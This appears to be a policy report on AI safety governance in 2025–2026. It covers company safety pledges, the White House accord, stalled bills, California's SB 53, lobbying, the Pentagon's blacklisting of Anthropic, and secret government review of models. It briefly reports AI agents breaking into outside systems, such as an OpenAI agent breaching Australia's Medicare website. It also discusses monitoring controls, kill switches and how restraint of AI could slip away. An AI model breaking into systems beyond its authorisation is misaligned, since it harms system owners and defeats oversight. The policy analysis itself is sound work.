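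Resignations are weak evidence of how often companies break promises, because contented employees rarely explain themselves in public. They are more useful as evidence of how people inside the companies reason. Benton and Coxon both confirm that people at Anthropic thought about safety in terms of what rivals would do.

### Separating rivals from other causes

Companies don't always abandon safety promises because of competition. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, and the tests that would warn when a model was approaching it, before training models that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* revealed that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having done all of this. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its later revisions. The March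 2025 change log gives "unnecessary complexity" as the reason for the change, because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat levels.

Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. That may be correct, but the timing suggests another cause, that a company learns how hard a promise is to keep only when it is due. This could happen even to a company with no rivals, if it had a launch date and too few security engineers.

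Investors are another possible cause. Tech Trenches compares the history of Anthropic's pledge with the company's value, which rose from about $4 billion when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023 to $380 billion when it dropped the pledge and $965 billion by May 2026. The blog does not claim that one caused the other, and it is right not to, since competition and the models' abilities also grew over that period. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worries that being a public company will push Anthropic to protect its lead. The Pentagon was also pressing Anthropic that February to relax its limits on military use, and set a deadline on the day version 3.0 came out, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. That dispute was about how customers could use Claude, so it probably had little to do with the pause pledge.

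Companies sometimes keep safety promises despite competition. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could match all the participants in its public bug bounty programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It met the goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But this goal never required Anthropic to hold back a release. Across these cases, companies have kept promises that add work more reliably than promises that would stop a launch.

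Working out how much of this is due to rivals would require a dated log of every major release. Before testing began, the company would record how long it planned to test the model and which safeguards it required. Afterwards it would record what it did, who asked for more time, who refused, and the reason given at the time. Outsiders could then compare the dates of rivals' launches with the shortfall in testing, which is the planned time minus the actual time. Because the shortfall is measured against the plan, a minor update that needs only a short test would not count as evidence of haste.

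Suppose a company planned six weeks of tests for each of ten models, but lost an average of two weeks of testing when a rival had just announced a launch and two days when none had. Pressure from rivals would be the most likely cause. If it lost as much time before quarterly results or when the security team was short of staff, pressure from investors or bad planning would explain it better. Ten releases would not give a precise answer, but several companies now release enough models for a pattern to emerge within a year or two.

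Parts of this record already exist. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its competitors whenever it relies on their risks to justify going ahead, and OpenAI has promised to announce any relaxation made because of a rival. Neither rule covers a company that shortens its tests without giving a reason. Spending figures would also help. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in one sample week in July. The company's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. One week can't show a trend, but weekly figures set beside the dates of rivals' launches would show whether safety researchers lose computing power when a competitor gets close.

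## How far companies shape the rules that bind them

A law could hold companies to their safety promises when competition is close, but only if the companies don't control its contents. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the US government responded mainly with another set of company promises.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump gave a lunch for about 20 technology executives and investors, and six of them signed a one-page agreement with him: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists guests who did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The accord therefore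 covers Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon, two of the three big cloud companies.

The signatories agreed that every company building frontier models should have four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
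2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The six companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and allowed that the four layers might one day become law.

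The agreement contains no deadlines or penalties. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own evaluator. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not specify them.

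In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States compared the accord with the agreements the committee uses to attach conditions to foreign takeovers. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's central sentence begins with what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. By the negotiator's account, a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way, and the only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet. The closing lines are a little firmer, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and a regulator would have to rely on that phrase.

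### What the companies had done and what they had asked for

The accord required little new, since the leading developers already had versions of all four layers. Two weeks earlier, some signatories had publicly backed much stronger measures. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Amodei wanted every American frontier developer regulated, with mandatory transparency and outside audits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

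| | Before the accord | What Amodei asked for in September | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks | Published safety frameworks | Common safety standards | Each company sets its own |
| Outside evaluators | Some testing, by invitation | Permanent access, much like an employee's | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |
| Pace of development | Each company decides | Agreed limits | Not mentioned |
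| Enforcement | Little beyond existing law | Regulation of all US frontier developers | No new legal duty |

The accord also resembles the commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, identifies one advance, that companies would embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. Under the published wording, however, companies are only to "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, who could do the job without being embedded.

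Amodei had dined alone with Trump two days before the signing, and on the Monday he gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, according to Görgen. Few lobbyists get such access, but the accord contained neither the regulation nor the slower pace he had asked for. Trump had already written on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax", and he may have wanted a voluntary agreement whatever the companies said.

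### First step or substitute

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In the summer, AI executives had offered the leaders of the G7, the group of large democratic economies, a shared system for setting standards. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society also helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable.

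Wheeler's career shows the risk of judging capture by someone's old employers. He ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries, then as a regulator imposed net neutrality rules that both industries fought. His publisher, Brookings, also takes money from companies he criticises. His critique of Trump's wider AI policy, *The empty national AI policy framework*, includes a notice that Google, Amazon and Meta give Brookings unrestricted donations.

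Defenders see the accord as a first step. Amodei called it "a start" and Zuckerberg a starting point for industry-wide standards. But Zachary Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that David Sacks treated it as finished. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, told public radio that the companies have good reasons to comply because the public distrusts AI and many of their staff are worried. He thought a law might eventually follow, though nobody was planning one soon (WBOI, *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders*, 2026).

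The 2023 commitments are a precedent for this defence, but not a reassuring one. They were also a first step, and Biden followed them with an executive order that October. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough. Trump revoked the order after succeeding Biden. A later president could do the same to any order backing the accord, so only an act of Congress would make the accord much more durable.

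The accord itself has had few visible results. At the lunch, Trump suggested a ten-member committee on AI safety, and by mid-October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate with the government and consult consumers and interest groups. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the force was aimed more at the industry's leadership than at regulation.

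Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that the body would define how companies report incidents, and that Altman told staff the developers would have to set it up without the government. OpenAI's record weakens the case for leaving this to developers. The company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

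### Bills that stalled in Congress

Several bills would have given the government the powers that the accord left out. The most complete was the Frontier Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July. As WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes it, the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers, and a company's duties would depend on its revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience.

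When Amodei published his call for a slowdown, the House had one week left to act before it recessed for the election. Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill stalled in late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two senators tried to pass AI bills quickly by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a vote if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it might cover software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Two weeks later, a Republican objection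 also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (2026)).

None of this shows capture by itself. Most bills fail, a single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, and Paul opposes most new regulation of any industry. A better candidate for capture is a White House meeting on 4 August, where companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed how the government would deal with frontier models. The government kept the resulting rulebook private, which left smaller developers unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Those developers can't object to rules they can't read, while their largest competitors have discussed the rules with the officials in charge.

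### State laws and the attempt to override them

Because Congress did not act, the states became the main source of binding rules. The industry's biggest legislative aim has therefore been pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

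Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states that kept such laws, and called for a draft federal law to replace them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so this one works mainly by making it expensive for states to keep regulating.

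California's SB 53 was one of the laws at stake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

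SB 53 therefore has the deadlines and penalties that the accord lacks, though a million-dollar fine is small for companies of this size. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, so a break-in like the one at Medicare might not count. Still, OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework partly to meet its duties in California, which is more than the White House accord has visibly produced.

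### The money

The best-known AI campaign fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI a year later. The fund favours a single national policy over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless there is a strong federal standard. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

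Companies also pay lobbyists directly. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Ranking companies by these totals would misrepresent their influence on safety rules, because much of Meta's spending concerned other subjects, such as privacy and children's use of social media. The totals also don't show which laws each company wanted, and Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes wanted different ones.

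Pre-emption by Congress, the most expensive goal, had failed twice by the end of 2025, and the December order delivered only part of it. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposite sides in the New York congressional primary, so at least some of the money cancelled out. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's frontier AI law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 despite the campaign against him.

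But campaign money can influence legislation without winning a vote. A legislator who sees a multimillion-dollar campaign target a colleague may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and there is no record of bills that were never written. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect by comparing how many AI bills state legislators sponsored before and after the funds appeared, in states where the funds were active and in states where they were not.

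### Evidence against capture

Some companies have lobbied for rules that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei's suggestions to Thune favored legislation. Trump was skeptical, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Companies have supported regulation that they could afford. In 2009 Philip Morris backed federal regulation of tobacco, while its smaller rivals complained that the law would protect the market leader. The charge that AI companies want similar protection is a reason to examine their proposals clause by clause, but it doesn't make their support for a rule worthless.

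The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is stronger evidence, since no company asked for it. On 30 September, the day after the accord, an agency spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). According to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026), the inquiry extends to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas covering safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to Engadget, it also wanted marketing materials and planned to question top executives.

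This is also the most likely way to enforce the accord. Mehta explained that the commission can treat a company's broken public commitment as a deceptive business practice. This works only if the commitment is clear enough to show that the company broke it. Investigators could easily establish that a company had no outside evaluator or no board committee, but they would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust". Without a deadline, the company could always answer that it was still working on them.

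By 1 October the FTC had not said whether its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI had found any violation or what it might do about one (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, so he is helping to promote the industry while investigating it. If the investigation ended quietly, that would not prove capture, but the commission should publish its reasons.

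Public comments show a similar pattern. Tran and colleagues found in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that businesses cite fewer sources than universities do, which the researchers see as conflicting with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Companies may have more influence on AI rules than the sparse evidence shows. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on federal rules in general, which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on the final text. They also cite a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If both findings hold for AI, companies may be influencing rules through meetings, the media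 or the prospect of a lawsuit, and very little of that influence would appear in the written record.

### When influence becomes hard to undo

Even reversible influence over the rules can have irreversible results. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. The August paper assumes that governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance.

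Barnett describes 15 ways in which restraining AI development could become difficult or impossible. Some concern hardware, such as chips spreading to places where nobody can track them. Others weaken the limit on training or put a dangerous model into circulation, and the rest make restraint politically harder. One political obstacle is the influence of AI companies, whose leaders stand to gain enormously from continued development and can be expected to lobby against limits. Barnett also mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

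Barnett classes company influence as reversible, because a new government could stop listening. But he classes five of the other changes as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and better training methods. Estimates of how much those methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and the length of the training run stays the same, one chip would be enough after a little over eight years at the slower rate, or about two years and three months at the faster rate, which is slightly longer than one term of the House of Representatives.

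So a company wouldn't have to capture a government permanently. Delaying a law by a few years could be enough if the technology became too widespread to control in the meantime. The difference between two years and eight matters a great deal here, and Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He wants chip production to stay in few hands and small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres. Both would make AI easier for governments to restrain, but critics of concentration will notice that they would also leave everyone else more dependent on the same companies.

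The argument is weaker for people who prefer other kinds of regulation. Barnett notes that legal liability or reporting duties would not need such complete tracking of chips. A government could introduce those fairly late if it still had the independence to do so.

### Telling capture from persuasion

Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches one group's wishes is not, by itself, evidence of capture, because the group may have had the better argument. To count as capture, the rule must also harm the public and be traceable to the industry.

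The White House accord probably fails the second test. In an Associated Press–NORC poll reported by CBS News, eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a voluntary agreement is a weak response to that concern. But Trump already opposed regulation, and at least one signatory wanted more of it than he would accept. Investors and advisers from the industry could have shaped his views, though that would be much harder to trace.

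California is a more revealing case because it has two versions of the law to compare. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and to hire outside auditors, and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, and one of his main stated reasons was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles out the largest models, but it leaves out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and most of the liability, which were the parts developers had fought hardest.

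The companies' objections therefore explain why Newsom accepted one bill and rejected the other, while his own stated objection doesn't, so industry influence is likely part of the explanation. That doesn't make the outcome capture, because between the two bills he commissioned a public report from academic experts, which recommended transparency first and which anyone could read and answer. Officials who can cite such advice from people with nothing to gain are in a much better position than those who can cite only a private meeting.

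Congress could compare its next AI bill with companies' submissions in the same way. Amodei's suggestions to Thune were private, but Thune could publish them alongside the eventual draft, together with any from OpenAI, Meta and smaller developers. Matching clauses would be unremarkable if independent experts had also recommended them. It would be reasonable to call a clause capture if it came only from a company's submission, weakened outside checks, and its sponsors defended it only by citing the company's wishes.

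## What governments do with their hold over AI companies

Companies influence the rules governments write, but governments can punish companies that refuse their demands. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two of its safety limits. The government was also privately holding back models it considered too risky to release.

### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon used Claude from March 2025 under rules specific to government customers, then in September demanded the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic says it then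 dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack people without a human decision. If that is right, Anthropic had given up most of its limits before the dispute became public.

Anthropic would not give up the last two because it believed Claude was not ready for safe use in either role. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the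 department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
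| Main ruling | 27 August: struck the label down | 25 September: upheld the label, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the record behind the government's actions "is slim". Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The law also required an adversary bent on sabotage or subversion, which did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms.

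The appeals court was applying the other law, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The company's motives were irrelevant because the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, but it rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. It also excused the Pentagon for skipping the required notice, reasoning that a warning would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush had nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

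Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November the administration urged the full court not to rehear the case, saying that it raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear it. Since 2018 the full court has overturned panels that sided with the president in three major cases. Three cases are few, but the conflict with the California ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

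### Whether the government had a good reason

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the label on CNBC the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. The Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a tool they can't use for weapons is a risk. These limits are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition. Michael may have been describing the terms before Anthropic's concessions, or the terms that contractors accept as ordinary customers. Publishing the contract language would settle which limits were in dispute.

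Katsas made a better argument. A supplier that can retrain a model can take away an ability that the armed forces rely on, and a commander might discover this during an operation. This should matter to people who worry about a few companies deciding important matters, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management.

But this argument only justifies buying from someone else. The Pentagon knew about the two limits, and it could have ended the contract. Forbidding a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military does not protect soldiers. That part of the order was most likely meant to frighten other suppliers, as Lin found. The label that survived in the appeals court is narrower, since it applies to contractors' work for the Pentagon and lets other federal agencies buy from Anthropic.

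The ruling could still affect every developer. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If training a refusal into a model counts as manipulating it, the Pentagon could put the same label on any of these companies. The Pentagon would also have to find that removing the product was necessary and that no milder step would do, but the majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

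So far the government has not made Anthropic loosen its two remaining limits. Anthropic says the Pentagon's security risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), yet investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public. A smaller developer with one big customer would have found it much harder to refuse. The two limits cover the uses that would matter most if a head of government allied with an AI company to seize power.

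### The cryptography discoveries

Secure websites, bank transfers and private messages depend on cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the US government that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on these problems. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked widely used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

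The administration asked the companies to pause the research. The NSA wanted any further work to stay with small teams in close contact with the agency. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that American companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The request to pause became public on 3 December.

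On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately. Both companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. They will finish moving their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

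There is a good case for withholding the methods, because publishing them now would give attackers a head start on every bank and hospital that hasn't upgraded. Ollie Whitehouse, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, so the companies did not make up the danger. American officials also fear that China could steal the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Secrecy can't protect everything, though, because someone who records encrypted messages today can keep them until a method of reading them appears.

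The case for pausing the research is weaker. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a case for careful disclosure and for continuing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for laying foundations of modern cryptography, argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would mostly delay defenders. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this interest doesn't obviously favour either answer. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article, and their statement mentions restricted access but no pause.

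Other critics distrust the NSA. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, thinks the agency planted weaknesses in encryption standards and that AI will expose them. He told a reporter in December that limits on AI are "not about keeping it from China. It's about keeping it from you." Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a government standard, and the standards agency dropped it the next year. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for Massie's amendment to stop the standards agency from consulting the NSA on changes to cryptography, but the final bill left it out (Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026)).

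In this case the NSA warned people away from the weak methods, which an agency protecting a secret way in would not do. But Massie has identified a real conflict of interest. The agency that hears first about a weakness also exploits weaknesses as part of its job, and it knew about this one months before the public did. Because the companies are withholding the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was necessary. Congress could ask for the dates in private without learning anything about the methods.

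### Who decides which models come out

The cryptography request was part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models under the government's voluntary testing programme, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

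According to Leicht, when Anthropic wanted to release Claude Fable 5, it had to demonstrate its classifiers, which are programs that spot and block dangerous requests, over several rounds of negotiation before the administration was satisfied. No law required this. Leicht thinks developers comply partly because they fear what the administration would otherwise do, and partly because they are worried about their own models.

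The government has kept the rulebook for these reviews private. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from the left and the right want it published. Lawmakers have called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Open-weight models also can't meet a standard that requires classifiers, so if the test is whether a developer can keep control of its model after release, the large closed companies will pass and open developers will fail.

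An informal system is also hard to challenge. Anthropic could sue over the supply-chain label because Hegseth had signed a formal determination, and judges could read the reasons for it. A developer that delays a model after a phone call has no order to take to court, and it may not want to sue if it hopes to sell to the government later.

The secrecy also makes it harder to judge the companies' own restraint. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic postponed its next model in November. Both companies presented these as their own decisions, which may be true. But VandeHei doesn't identify the models the administration held back, so outsiders can't rule out that officials contributed to some of the delays companies have taken credit for. If Anthropic extends its delay in January, it should say whether anyone in government asked it to.

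### Governments that rent what they need

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a danger seemed to show the department's strength, but it also showed how much the department needed the company. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In May, while the department was removing Claude, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and fixing software flaws, and said that the whole government was handling it.

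America's allies are in a weaker position. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports on an article by Emanuele Rossi for the Politeia Research Foundation. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman held bilateral meetings with heads of government, following the protocol normally used for states. Rossi argues that Western states keep legal authority and armies but rely on technology that they often neither develop nor own. Allies also depend on Washington, which has restricted the sharing of AI before and could do so again without consulting anyone. Britain or Italy could then lose access to OpenAI's models, however good their relations with the company.

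Rossi also doubts that the West can turn its lead into military strength before the lead disappears. The US government's testers put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek, using its own tests, put it about two months behind. If an army needs a year to choose a system, train people on it and connect it to its other systems, either lead would be gone before the system was ready. This gives governments a reason to press companies for early access to unreleased models, and it makes them reluctant to punish a supplier that would take another year to replace.

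### China's tighter hold

China's government has more control over its developers and uses it earlier. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". A national standard on security testing took effect in November 2025. The rules are mainly meant to control what people read. They exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

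The Chinese government also steers developers informally. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets. That August the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. In September the same newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. All three reports rely on unnamed sources, because the Chinese government, like the American one, gives much of its guidance in private.

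A Chinese developer that disagrees with the government has little chance of winning in court, and none has publicly clashed with the army over the company's terms of use. In exchange, the leading firms get state money. The government wants social control and independence from American technology, and a company that serves both aims can expect help.

Beijing's hold over Chinese AI companies has not done much to reduce the risks that worry Western researchers. Chinese companies continued to publish the weights of their best models in 2026, including the Z.ai model that could build complete cyberattack tools. A government that can choose which chips its developers use could presumably have stopped that release. If Beijing does restrict foreign access to its best models, as some reports suggest it may, the motive could as easily be commercial or military advantage as caution.

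### A check on companies or a merger with them

Some of this evidence supports the view that the state is the only real check on AI companies. The NSA has delayed models, which no campaigner or university has done. Officials are also getting companies to set deadlines for some of their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signers of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Companies took the cryptography findings to the government first, and the resulting public warning probably made the internet safer.

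Other evidence suggests that the state and the companies are merging. A few executives and intelligence officials decided together when the public would learn that some of its encryption was weak, and the White House then promoted the companies' statement alongside its own. The same large developers have seen rules that smaller ones have not. The Pentagon dispute fits less well, since partners don't usually blacklist each other, but it could fit an unequal merger in which the government punishes the one company that refuses, to deter the others.

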